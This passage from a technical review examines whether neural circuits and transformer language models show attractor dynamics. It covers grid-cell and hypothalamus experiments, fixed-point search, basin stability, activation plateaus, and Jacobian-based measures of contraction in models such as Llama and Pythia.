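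In a similar experiment, Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues (2005), in *Progressive Transformation of Hippocampal Neuronal Representations in “Morphed” Environments*, instead found that activity changed gradually as the shape changed. They too considered sharp, coordinated transitions a defining property of an attractor network, so their result is evidence against such a network under the conditions they tested.

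Training is a plausible reason for the disagreement. In earlier work with boxes that differed only in shape, the group that found the abrupt switch had seen cells begin to respond differently to the two shapes, one cell at a time, over days or weeks. *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*, a 2026 recollection by a member of the group, still calls the octagon experiment a classic demonstration of attractors. But the same brain region can evidently respond gradually or abruptly depending on what the animal has learned. Language models might also have basins for some facts and not others, so testing a few famous capitals wouldn't show whether they have basins for facts in general.

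Khona and Fiete consider the evidence for circuits with many separate attractors less direct than the evidence for continuous attractors. Factual recall through attractors would require the less established type, with a separate attractor for each of a very large number of facts.

### Relations that survive a change of input

Some of the best evidence for continuous attractors comes from grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. In *Specific evidence of low-dimensional continuous attractor dynamics in grid cells*, Yoon, Buice and colleagues (2013) recorded several of these cells at once in rats. The combined activity of cells with similar spacing stayed close to a two-dimensional surface. The relations between pairs of cells also persisted when individual cells' responses became heavily distorted.

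Comparing pairs of cells matters because a single cell's response can change for many reasons. If each cell only followed its own input, distorting the responses should also have disturbed the relations between cells. Those relations stayed the same, which suggests that the cells constrain one another.

Larger recordings gave the same result. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* reports that the correlations between grid cells, 747 of them from four animals, persisted even when the cells changed where they fired. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, used still larger recordings to study the shape of the surface, which is a torus, like the outside of a doughnut. Cells that track the direction of an animal's head are a particularly good test of invariance. Khona and Fiete report that their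 joint activity forms a ring, and that the same ring appears during REM sleep, when the animal isn't turning its head.

These observations were made without intervention, so another brain region with the same structure could be imposing it. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in the hypothalamus of male mice in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Earlier recordings there had suggested a line attractor, with position along the line showing how aggressive the mouse's internal state was. But a slowly rising sensory signal, or activity inherited from another region, could have produced the same recordings.

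The team recorded neurons while a mouse watched other mice fight, and fitted a statistical model to identify which neurons moved activity along the line and which moved it away from the line. They then took the other mice away, which removed the original input, and used light to activate five chosen neurons at a time. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

In eight mice, activity rose after each pulse to the neurons for the line and decayed too slowly to return to its starting level before the next pulse, so it accumulated until the third pulse. In seven mice, pulses to the other group pushed the activity off the line, and it soon returned. Activating neurons outside both groups had neither effect.

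The most convincing experiment combined the two kinds of pulse. Vinograd and colleagues first moved the activity to a new position along the line and then pushed it off the line. The activity returned to the new position, whereas a fixed input would have brought it back to the original one. They call the line attractor approximate because activity along it eventually decays. The decay was slower in mice whose line neurons influenced one another more strongly (R² = 0.87), which fits the theory. However, eight mice are a small sample for a correlation.

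### Searching for fixed points

Researchers who have a complete artificial network can look for its fixed points directly. The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, who studied recurrent networks, which apply the same weights to their own state again and again. For a map f, the method works like this:

1. Hold the input constant, often at zero.
2. Measure how far the network would move from a state x in one step. Half the square of that distance is q(x) = ½|f(x) − x|², which is zero only at a fixed point.
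3. Start from many states that the network visits during its task, and adjust each one until q stops falling.
4. Keep the results where q is almost zero, and merge duplicates. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, accepts a point when its measure of squared speed is below 10⁻¹⁰.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each point to see whether nearby states approach it or move away.

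The last step is necessary because the search does not follow the network's own dynamics. With f(x) = (3x − x³)/2, applying the map repeatedly moves 0.2 up toward 1. But q decreases toward 0, so a search from 0.2 ends at 0. The slope of 1.5 there shows that 0 is an unstable fixed point, not an attractor. Finding unstable fixed points is useful because they often lie on the boundaries between basins, and the network would almost never settle on them by itself.

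Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits, each set by brief pulses. They searched from 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points, which nobody had designed into the network. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles, stable in every direction but one. When they gradually strengthened a pulse, the network passed closer and closer to a saddle before the bit flipped.

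In another task, the network had to produce a wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. The search found a fixed point for each of the 51 inputs, but each point existed only while its input was on. A fixed point found in a language model under a constant prompt would also exist only while that prompt was present.

Researchers have also applied the method to language. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) examined networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative and, with the input set to zero, found approximate line attractors. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) also studied such networks, starting its search from 10,000 hidden states.

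An ordinary transformer has no single f to search because its layers differ, so the method suits models that repeat the same block of layers. For other models, researchers can compute the Jacobian of several consecutive layers together and check whether it shrinks small differences between states.

### Basin stability

The Jacobian describes only how a system responds to very small disturbances. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) illustrate this with a simplified model of the Amazon rainforest in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*. If tree cover is above a critical level, the forest grows back to a stable level of 1 − x/r, where r is the growth rate and x is the death rate. Otherwise, it dies.

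With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at 80% cover, and small deviations shrink at a rate of r − x = 0.8. If a drier climate raises the critical level from 20% to 70%, the rate stays at 0.8, so a test with tiny disturbances would find no change. But the share of possible starting levels from which the forest returns to 80% cover falls from 80% to 30%.

Basin stability is the share of starting states in a chosen region from which the system reaches the attractor. To estimate it, researchers draw T starting states at random from the region, run the system from each one and count the number of runs, M, that reach the attractor. The estimate is p = M/T, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/T).

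If 80 of 100 disturbed states return, the estimated return rate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 4 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 1.96 × 4 percentage points, or 72% to 88%. Halving its width would take about 400 trials. The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If all 100 states returned, it would give a standard error of zero, even though a system with a true return rate of 97% would produce that result about one time in 20.

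The interval also assumes that the trials are independent. If researchers disturb one hidden state a hundred times, they learn about only one prompt. Their uncertainty about facts in general depends mainly on how many facts they test.

The choice of region also matters. Menck and colleagues found no qualitative difference between the regions they tried for their networks of oscillators, but hidden states have so many dimensions that random pushes can miss a nearby boundary. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push of length 10 typically moves the state by only about 10/64, or 0.16, along any one direction. If the boundary between "Paris" and "Lyon" lies 1 unit away in one direction, almost no random push of that length will cross it. The estimated basin stability could be close to 100% even though a much smaller push in the right direction would change the answer. Researchers therefore need to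 test deliberate pushes toward competing answers as well as random ones.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as a return. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) points out that a complete return usually takes infinitely long, so an estimate needs a time limit. In a transformer, that limit is short because only the layers after the disturbance can reduce it. If researchers disturb a state after layer 20 of 32, and each of the 12 remaining layers reduces the disturbance by 10%, then about 28% of it will be left at the end. A test that required 90% recovery would count this as a failure, even though every layer moved the disturbed state closer to the undisturbed one. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the distance between the two states after each layer.

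Some basins are too irregular for one number to describe. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) discusses basins with fractal boundaries and basins that interleave at very fine scales. With such basins, two systems could have the same basin stability even though one is far more sensitive to small disturbances.

### The tests in a transformer

Most of these tests have a version for language models, though some lose part of their meaning.

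| Test | Version for a transformer | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Activity stays near a few states | Compare hidden states across many wordings of one question, and with those for other questions | Wordings of the same question end no closer together, relative to other questions, than they were in earlier layers |
| Activity returns after a disturbance | Push a hidden state at one layer and track its distance from the undisturbed run | The distance stays the same or grows |
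| Activity switches abruptly as the input changes gradually | Blend the states for France's and Japan's capitals in small steps | Later hidden states change as gradually as the blend |
| The same states appear across conditions | Change the language, the wording and the preceding text | The final state depends on these as much as on the fact |
| Activity persists without input | No direct counterpart within a forward pass | Does not apply |
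| Fixed points are stable | Compute the Jacobian over a run of layers, or search for fixed points in a looped model | Small differences grow in directions that matter for the answer |
| Basin stability is high | Count how many pushes of a stated size and type end near the basin centre | The share is no higher for facts the model knows than for facts it doesn't |

The blending test has to measure hidden states, because the model's output token will switch abruptly whether or not there are attractors. The toy MLP, which has no attractor, would still change from "Paris" to "Tokyo" at some point in the blend.

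Neuroscientists test whether neural activity persists after a stimulus is removed. This test has no counterpart in language models because researchers cannot remove the prompt halfway through a forward pass. They can block attention to the prompt in later layers, but a stable state after that would be weak evidence of an attractor, since the residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers have added unless a later layer cancels it. Activity that lasts for seconds in the brain needs an explanation because a single neuron usually retains its input for only 10 to 100 milliseconds.

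The prompt creates a more serious problem for the test of return. Khona and Fiete accept that brain circuits always receive some input, and call a circuit effectively autonomous if the input is steady and does not favour any candidate state. In "The capital of France is", the word "France" favours one. If researchers disturb the hidden state at "is", later attention layers can copy information about France again from the undisturbed tokens and restore the answer. The input would then be restoring the state, as it does in the system where x moves halfway toward u.

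Activation patching could help separate the explanations. Researchers would take the hidden state at "is" from a prompt about Japan, at a layer where it already contains "Tokyo", add a small random disturbance and insert it into the prompt about France. If the later layers get the answer from the prompt, the state should move toward the Paris state. If they mostly pass along their input, it should stay near the Tokyo state and keep the disturbance. An attractor for the Japanese fact would keep it near the Tokyo state but remove the disturbance, even though the prompt still contains "France".

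## Whether disturbed activations return to their course

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used the neuroscientists' test to check whether hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B return to their course after being disturbed. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of a sentence with an artificial one and followed it through the later layers. When they made the replacement in the middle layers, the state moved back toward its usual path, which they compare to the behaviour of a "pseudo-attractor".

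To make the artificial states, they recorded the last token's hidden state for 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, twice in each of the 32 layers. They then found the two directions along which these states varied most, called the first two principal components, and plotted the states along them. They laid a grid of 10 by 10 points over the plot, converted each grid point back into a full hidden state, and inserted it at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31. For every insertion, the model's input was "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

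States inserted at layers 7, 15 and 23 followed more similar paths, and stayed closer to the undisturbed path, than states inserted at layers 0 and 31. Layer 31 is a poor test because a state inserted there has almost no layers left to recover in. The abstract places the attractor-like dynamics "in the lower layers", which is an odd description of these results, because layers 7, 15 and 23 are spread across the middle of the model and states inserted at layer 0, the lowest layer tested, strayed further from the undisturbed path.

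The intervention removed nearly everything the model had computed about the sentence, because each artificial state kept its own position along only two directions and took the average value along all the others. That average covered all layers, and hidden states grow with depth, so the states inserted at layer 0 were probably far too large. This may be why they strayed. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that a model might respond differently to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts.

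It is also unclear what the states returned to. States from the 1,000 passages followed a similar path across the map, so a state's position seems to depend more on its layer than on the text. A state that rejoins the path looks normal for its layer, but it could still differ from the original state in thousands of other directions. The sentence is also not a factual query. After its final full stop, the model predicts how the text might continue, so there is no particular fact for the state to return to.

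### Recovery that comes from the prompt

Even a complete return would not prove that the activations were drawn to an attractor. Fernando and Guitchounts changed only the last token's state, so the later layers could have restored it by attending to the rest of the prompt, which was undisturbed.

Suppose the state at "is" in "The capital of France is" contains 2 units of Paris and 1 unit of Lyon halfway through the model. Attention later adds 6 units of Paris from "France". Researchers erase the first 2 units in one run and leave a second run unchanged.

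| | Undisturbed run | Disturbed run | Angle between the states | Distance between the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the disturbance | 2 Paris, 1 Lyon | 0 Paris, 1 Lyon | 63° | 2 |
| At the end | 8 Paris, 1 Lyon | 6 Paris, 1 Lyon | 2° | 2 |

Both runs produce "Paris", and the two states end up pointing in almost the same direction. But the distance between them has not changed, so no layer has pulled the disturbed state back. Attention could react to the disturbance by copying more from "France". This would also shrink the distance, but the recovery would still depend on the prompt.

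If the model recovers during factual recall, a likely explanation is that it can still retrieve the answer after the disturbance. According to Geva and colleagues, attention brings the answer to the last token only in the upper layers, so researchers who disturb that token's state at layer 7 do so before the answer has arrived.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can hold the attention outputs fixed. They record the vector a that attention adds in the undisturbed run and add exactly the same vector in the disturbed run. If h is the undisturbed state before a layer and δ is the disturbance, the difference between the two runs after that layer is

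δ + MLP(h + a + δ) − MLP(h + a)

In this control, attention adds the same vector to both runs, so the distance between them can shrink only if the MLPs counteract the disturbance. If it still shrinks, the MLPs can correct the state without attention reacting to the disturbance; otherwise, the recovery needed attention. Another control is to remove the rest of the prompt, which leaves no other tokens for attention to draw on. Fernando and Guitchounts report neither control.

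### When only the output stays the same

Discussions of recovery often treat three findings as one: that the output does not change, that the state returns, and that it returns to a stored fact. A stable output is by far the easiest to find, and it can occur without any recovery of the state.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was disturbed, which ruined it. The researchers suspect that many parts of a model contribute separately to each prediction, so losing one contribution rarely changes the result. If so, a model can stay accurate without its activations returning to their original course.

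The research on activation plateaus began with a similar observation. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's state near the start of GPT-2 small toward random directions, keeping its length constant. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves a state by 68% of its length. When the starting state was itself random, with the same mean and covariance as real states, the probabilities began to change immediately. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) also found no plateaus around artificial states they built from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler parts.

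The plateaus in GPT-2 depend on starting from a state the model could have produced. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the reason may be trivial, since GPT-2 may behave oddly whenever its states are unlike any it had in training. Heimersheim also later lost confidence in a second result, that pushes toward other real states have more effect than random pushes, because the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

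In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's state after the first layer with a mixture of the states from two prompts, then gradually changed the proportions. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, the final hidden state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. With "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same prompt with "dust" as its last word, the final hidden state changed steadily. They conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions" and similar prompts in the same one.

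They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models changed almost evenly. The regions therefore come from learning, although Gemma was an exception.

However, learning can make a model robust for reasons unrelated to facts. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that during pretraining, Pythia models became robust to disturbed input embeddings at the same time as they developed massive activations, which are extremely large values in the hidden states. These values push states away from the boundaries where individual neurons switch on or off, whatever the text is about.

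Janiak and colleagues measured the state after the last layer, which the model converts directly into its prediction, so their result is about the output. Their mist and dust example also doesn't look like convergence to a point. If both prompts were drawn to one state, blending them should have made little difference, but the curve shows only how the change was distributed, not how large it was.

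A disturbance can also leave the next token unchanged but alter later ones, so checking only the next token can miss its effect. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, persistently rotated different parts of the hidden state while models generated text. Rotating the directions that varied most between prompts changed the text immediately. Rotating the next most variable directions changed it only several tokens later.

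### When the state itself comes back

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector for a concept such as "trumpets" to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's hidden states for one sentence of the prompt. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states rose back toward 1, meaning that the two pointed in nearly the same direction again. The component along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially.

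The similarity could have risen only because the states grew, as in the Paris example. The decay is better evidence, since growth alone would not reduce that component, but the disturbance could have moved into other directions. Some trace of it did survive. When the researchers disturbed one of ten sentences at an early layer and asked the model which one they had disturbed, it picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Attention had carried information about the disturbance to the end of the prompt. A token's state can therefore recover even though the model's state as a whole has not.

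In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) control for the model rereading the prompt, which most of this work does not do. They blended the last token's states from two prompts in GPT-2 Large and measured the result at every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper, and the number of layers between the blend and the measurement mattered more than their position in the model. Holding the attention outputs at their average over all the blends changed the curves only a little, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely. Rereading the prompt therefore cannot be the main cause of these plateaus.

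However, the study measured relative distance, which is a state's distance from the first prompt's state, A, divided by the sum of its distances from A and from the second prompt's state, B. Suppose a blended state starts 1 unit from A and 3 units from B, and later layers leave it 2 units from A and 18 from B. The relative distance falls from 0.25 to 0.1, which looks like attraction to A, but the state is now twice as far from A. Layers could therefore produce a plateau by stretching the region between two states without contracting the region around either one. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the MLPs were much more sensitive at the boundary than on the plateaus, which fits stretching at the boundary but doesn't establish that distances on the plateaus shrink.

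Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, make the strongest claim, that hidden states lie in a cluster of "attracting basins". They rotated states of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B through a full circle and measured how fast the state several layers later changed in response. Between two states from real text, they found a barrier where a small rotation had a large effect, with a region on each side where the effect was smaller. Pairs of random states with realistic statistics mostly had no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

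In these newer models, unlike in GPT-2, a single artificial state was also in a region of low sensitivity. Low sensitivity around one state therefore doesn't reliably show that the state is special, and the barrier between two states is more informative. In some tests, Finlayson and colleagues removed all the context except a marker at the start of the text, so the model could not reread the prompt. But they too measured compression relative to neighbouring regions, so their basins could also result from stretching at the barriers.

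Finlayson and colleagues also inserted artificial states and let the layers act on them. At first, the lengths of these states changed abnormally from layer to layer, but after more layers they grew at about the same rate as those of real states. They interpret this as the model moving the states into more natural regions. That is plausible, but many different states share the same growth rate, so we cannot tell from it whether a disturbed state has regained its original content.

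The basins have some influence on what a model writes. When the researchers moved one token's state into a "refusal" basin, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to explain why the sky is blue. In another test, they pushed English states toward Chinese and chose the size of each push so that the state landed in the Chinese basin. With this method, 10.6% of next tokens were not Chinese, compared with 11.2% for the best fixed-size push. On a different collection of texts, the shares were 6.6% and 8.2%. These improvements are small, but the basins helped predict how far to push.

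Layers also correct one another without any disturbance. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer just added, mostly through its MLP. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

This mechanism cannot explain plateaus in general, because GPT-2 has plateaus and Patrawala and colleagues did not find the mechanism there. They suggest that one layer produces several possible interpretations of a token and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. They did not test this directly, but the number of corrections per token does rise by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. If they are right, these corrections, too, come partly from the prompt.

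### Which disturbances models suppress

Theorists also explain plateaus as a result of noise suppression. Language models probably represent more features, such as "female" or "written in French", than their hidden states have dimensions. The features then overlap, much like the stored facts in an associative memory, and each active feature slightly activates many others. To compute with these features, a model has to suppress this noise while still responding to a real change in one feature. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along a single feature than to an equally strong push along a mixture of two.

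Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, using six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. They rotated a hidden state at layer 2 toward a chosen direction without changing its length, which they call a norm-matched perturbation, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved from its undisturbed value. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance that the less responsive direction could produce.

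They obtained their main candidates for features by contrast. For gender, they took the average difference between the states for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then combined two directions, such as gender and wealth, in different proportions and found where each mixture broke the plateau. If x and y are the amounts of push along the two directions at that point, and x₁ and y₁ are the amounts needed along each direction alone, the points approximately follow

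(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and once each direction is rescaled by its own breaking point, a mixture breaks the plateau exactly as easily as a pure push. With p above 2 the curve bulges outward, so a mixture has to be larger. Gemma-2-9B gave these exponents:

| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts such as gender, wealth and language | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
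| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The median exponent for the contrasts was 2.30. The exponent stayed above 2 in all six models and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the source of the text. It fell steadily to about 2 as they rotated the contrast directions toward random ones. The differences between unrelated texts are a particularly good control, because the researchers built them the same way as the contrasts, but without a shared concept.

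With an exponent of p = 2, the response has at most as many independent preferred directions as the hidden state has dimensions, which is too few if there are more features than dimensions. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

The effect is fairly small, though. A push that mixes two equally sensitive directions in equal parts has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along just one of them. With p = 2.3, that makes it about 5% larger. It would have to be 41% larger if each direction had a completely independent threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher because their contrasts only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

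These results are good evidence that models treat some directions specially, but they are less informative about attractors. The exponent describes the shape of a plateau's edge, and a plateau of any shape can exist without a point that attracts nearby states. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention "broad basins of attraction" as a possible explanation for the plateaus other than error correction. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not behave like features.

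A push toward a competing answer is more like a change in one feature than like random noise. If models suppress scattered noise but not changes to single features, a state could recover well from random pushes and still be pushed easily from "Paris" to "Lyon".

### Whether the state returns to a fact

None of these experiments showed a state returning to a stored fact. Their prompts were a line from a film, short pieces of web text and unfinished sentences from stories. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues identified were for languages and refusals.

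Repeating the plateau experiments with factual questions would require changing more than the prompts. Most of those experiments disturbed the last token's state in the first few layers. In both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", the last token is "is", and its state in those layers probably contains little about either country. Blending the two states would therefore change almost nothing, and a flat curve would not be evidence that disturbed activations return to their course.

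Researchers could disturb the state at "is" after the answer has reached it, but few layers would then remain, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus need many layers to become sharp. The state at "France" is a better target because, according to patching experiments by Hochman and colleagues, the subject's state contains what the model needs by an early layer. Researchers could push this state toward the one for "Japan", hold the attention outputs fixed, and measure its distance from the states for "France" in other wordings of the question. If the disturbed state moved closer to those states in absolute terms, that would be much better evidence of an attractor than a stable answer would be.

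The state might still be an attractor for France rather than for the fact about its capital. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare questions about France's capital with questions about its currency. The states at "France" could be very similar or even identical in both, depending on the word order. Finlayson and colleagues expect their picture of separate basins to become more complicated in cases like this, when the same token appears in slightly different contexts.

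## Whether the layers draw nearby states together

Researchers can test only a limited number of changes to a hidden state, which has 4,096 independent directions in Llama 3.1 8B. A layer's Jacobian describes how the layer's output responds to a small change in any direction. If recalling a fact pulls nearby states together, the Jacobians should shrink the differences between them. Several papers from 2026 measured Jacobians in trained language models.

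### Measuring growth and shrinkage

A layer whose Jacobian at a given hidden state is J turns a small disturbance δ to that state into Jδ. The combined Jacobian of several consecutive layers is the product of their individual Jacobians.

The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a disturbance along a set of perpendicular directions. A layer whose J has singular values of 3 and 0.5 triples a disturbance in one direction and halves it in another. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which any disturbance can grow. The spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, instead determines whether disturbances eventually die out when the same map is applied repeatedly.

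The finite-time Lyapunov exponent converts growth over L layers into an average rate per layer:

exponent = (1/L) × ln(final size of the disturbance / initial size)

If 12 layers each shrink a disturbance by 10%, the exponent is ln 0.9, or about −0.105. If the disturbance instead doubles over the 12 layers, the exponent is about +0.058. The exponent depends on the direction of the disturbance, and the largest comes from the largest singular value of the combined Jacobian.

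Near a stable point attractor, all the exponents should be negative. For a line attractor, the exponent along the line is about zero and the rest are negative. Chaotic attractors have at least one positive exponent, so nearby states on them move apart, and they could not return a disturbed state to a particular fact. Over a few dozen layers, negative exponents show only contraction. An attractor for a fact needs contraction, but contraction does not prove that one exists.

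### Two ways to misjudge contraction

The eigenvalues of single layers can be misleading about what the layers do together. Suppose two layers have the Jacobians A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]. Both have only zero eigenvalues, and so a spectral radius of 0, and applying either matrix twice would erase any disturbance. But applying B and then A stretches the disturbance (1, 0) by a factor of 4, first to (0, 2) and then to (4, 0).

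A and B are non-normal matrices, which lack a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The singular values of a normal matrix are the sizes of its eigenvalues, but a non-normal matrix can stretch some vectors even when its eigenvalues are small. A's eigenvalues are all zero, for example, yet one of its singular values is 2. Large singular values in single layers also don't guarantee that the whole stack stretches anything, since applying A twice maps every vector to zero. A transformer's layers all differ, so only the singular values of their combined Jacobian measure how much the stack stretches or shrinks small differences between states.

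The other difficulty is that hidden states usually grow as they pass through the layers. Suppose a disturbance grows from 1 to 3 while the state grows from 10 to 100. The distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states triples, but the relative deviation falls from 10% to 3%, or 0.3 times its original value. Over 20 layers, the exponent is +0.055 for the distance and −0.060 for the relative deviation, so the same run counts as expansion by one measure and contraction by the other.

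The relative measure is worth considering because transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention block and each MLP. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, show that this normalisation divides a disturbance by the size of the state and removes the part that only makes the state longer or shorter. Later layers therefore respond to the relative deviation.

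However, the relative deviation also shrinks if the layers add the same large vector to every state. This would bring even the states for France's capital and Japan's capital closer together relative to their size, so it would not be attraction to a particular fact.

### What training does to single layers

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token's state in 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. It also measured OLMo with its initial random weights and partway through training, which separates the effects of training from those of the architecture.

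In untrained OLMo, every layer after the first has eigenvalues clustered near 1, so these layers leave small disturbances almost unchanged. Training spreads the eigenvalues out. In the middle layers of trained Llama, 17% to 30% of them have a magnitude above 1 and the rest are smaller. The paper's appendix gives a conflicting range of 33% to 61%, but under either range the layers have both expanding and contracting directions.

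Layers also scale different directions by very different amounts. In Llama's middle layers, the largest singular value is typically 100 to 1,000 times the smallest, and in the early and late layers it is about 100,000 to a million times the smallest. The smallest singular values drop sharply in those early and late layers, so some directions nearly vanish. This is fairly direct evidence of contraction, though only in part of the space.

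About 98% of the eigenvalues are complex numbers, so the layers rotate disturbances as well as stretching or shrinking them. A matrix of random numbers of the same size would have about 99%, so the high share is not remarkable in itself.

The amount of non-normality is more informative. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is complete in a normal matrix, which scores 1, and would score 0.016 by chance. In Llama, the score rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. In OLMo's middle layers, training lowered the average score from 0.95 to 0.65.

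The rise in Llama occurs mainly because a larger share of the late layers' Jacobian is the unchanged copy of the old state, which neither stretches nor shrinks anything. What each layer adds stays strongly non-normal throughout, with scores below about 0.20, so the rise does not show that late layers settle toward a stable state.

### A bottleneck without a collapse

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and calculated the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the response. They squared the singular values, divided each square by the total so that they sum to 1, and raised e to the entropy of the result. The effective rank is 436 for Llama's last layer alone but 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For all of OLMo's layers together, it is about 326 before training and 42 after.

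This bottleneck does not necessarily mean that states converge. If a stack of layers stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left the other 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would be about 7.1, although no two states would have moved closer together. This is because effective rank depends on the relative sizes of the singular values, while contraction requires singular values below 1.

Another experiment suggests that growth in a few directions contributes a lot. The researchers removed the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian and kept its eigenvalues. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they doubled the non-normal part, the effective rank fell to 2.5. In the trained models, restoring the non-normal part also made the combined Jacobian several orders of magnitude larger. As with A and B, the eigenvalues of the individual layers would not have predicted their combined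 effect.

To compute the Jacobians, the team ran each layer on a single token without the earlier ones. This usefully rules out rereading the prompt as the source of any contraction they found. But it also means the MLP did not receive the information that attention normally brings from other tokens, so the results call for caution because the layers were working under unusual conditions.

The eigenvalues also come from Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 samples. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average can have completely different eigenvalues from the matrices being averaged. Suppose a layer rotates disturbances 90 degrees to the left in one text and 90 degrees to the right in another. Neither rotation shrinks the disturbances, but the average of the two is a matrix of zeros, which would make the layer appear to erase them.

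### Sensitive layers in a less sensitive stack

Farid avoided both problems by letting the tokens of a 16-token prompt interact and by averaging the exponents instead of the Jacobians. He followed the 6-layer Pythia-70M through 11 stages of training and the 12-layer Pythia-160M through 6 stages. For each of eight prompts, he estimated the largest singular value of every layer and of the whole stack.

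| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single layer, relative to the growth of the state | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence of the layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

An exponent of 0.75 for a single layer means stretching by a factor of about 2, and 2.32 means a factor of about 10. Training therefore makes single layers much more sensitive. The exponent of the whole stack rises much less, because the directions that one layer stretches most are usually not the ones that the next layer stretches most. Coherence measures this alignment as the logarithm of the whole stack's stretching divided by the sum of the logarithms for the single layers. It would be 1 if the direction each layer stretched most were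 also the one the next layer stretched most.

Farid calls the stretching of the whole stack moderate, which is fair per layer. But an exponent of 1.1 over six layers multiplies a disturbance by about 700, and 0.58 over 12 layers multiplies it by about 1,000. The stack's exponent is not adjusted for the growth of the states, so some of this stretching may disappear when measured relative to their size. In absolute terms, these models do not draw all nearby states toward one point.

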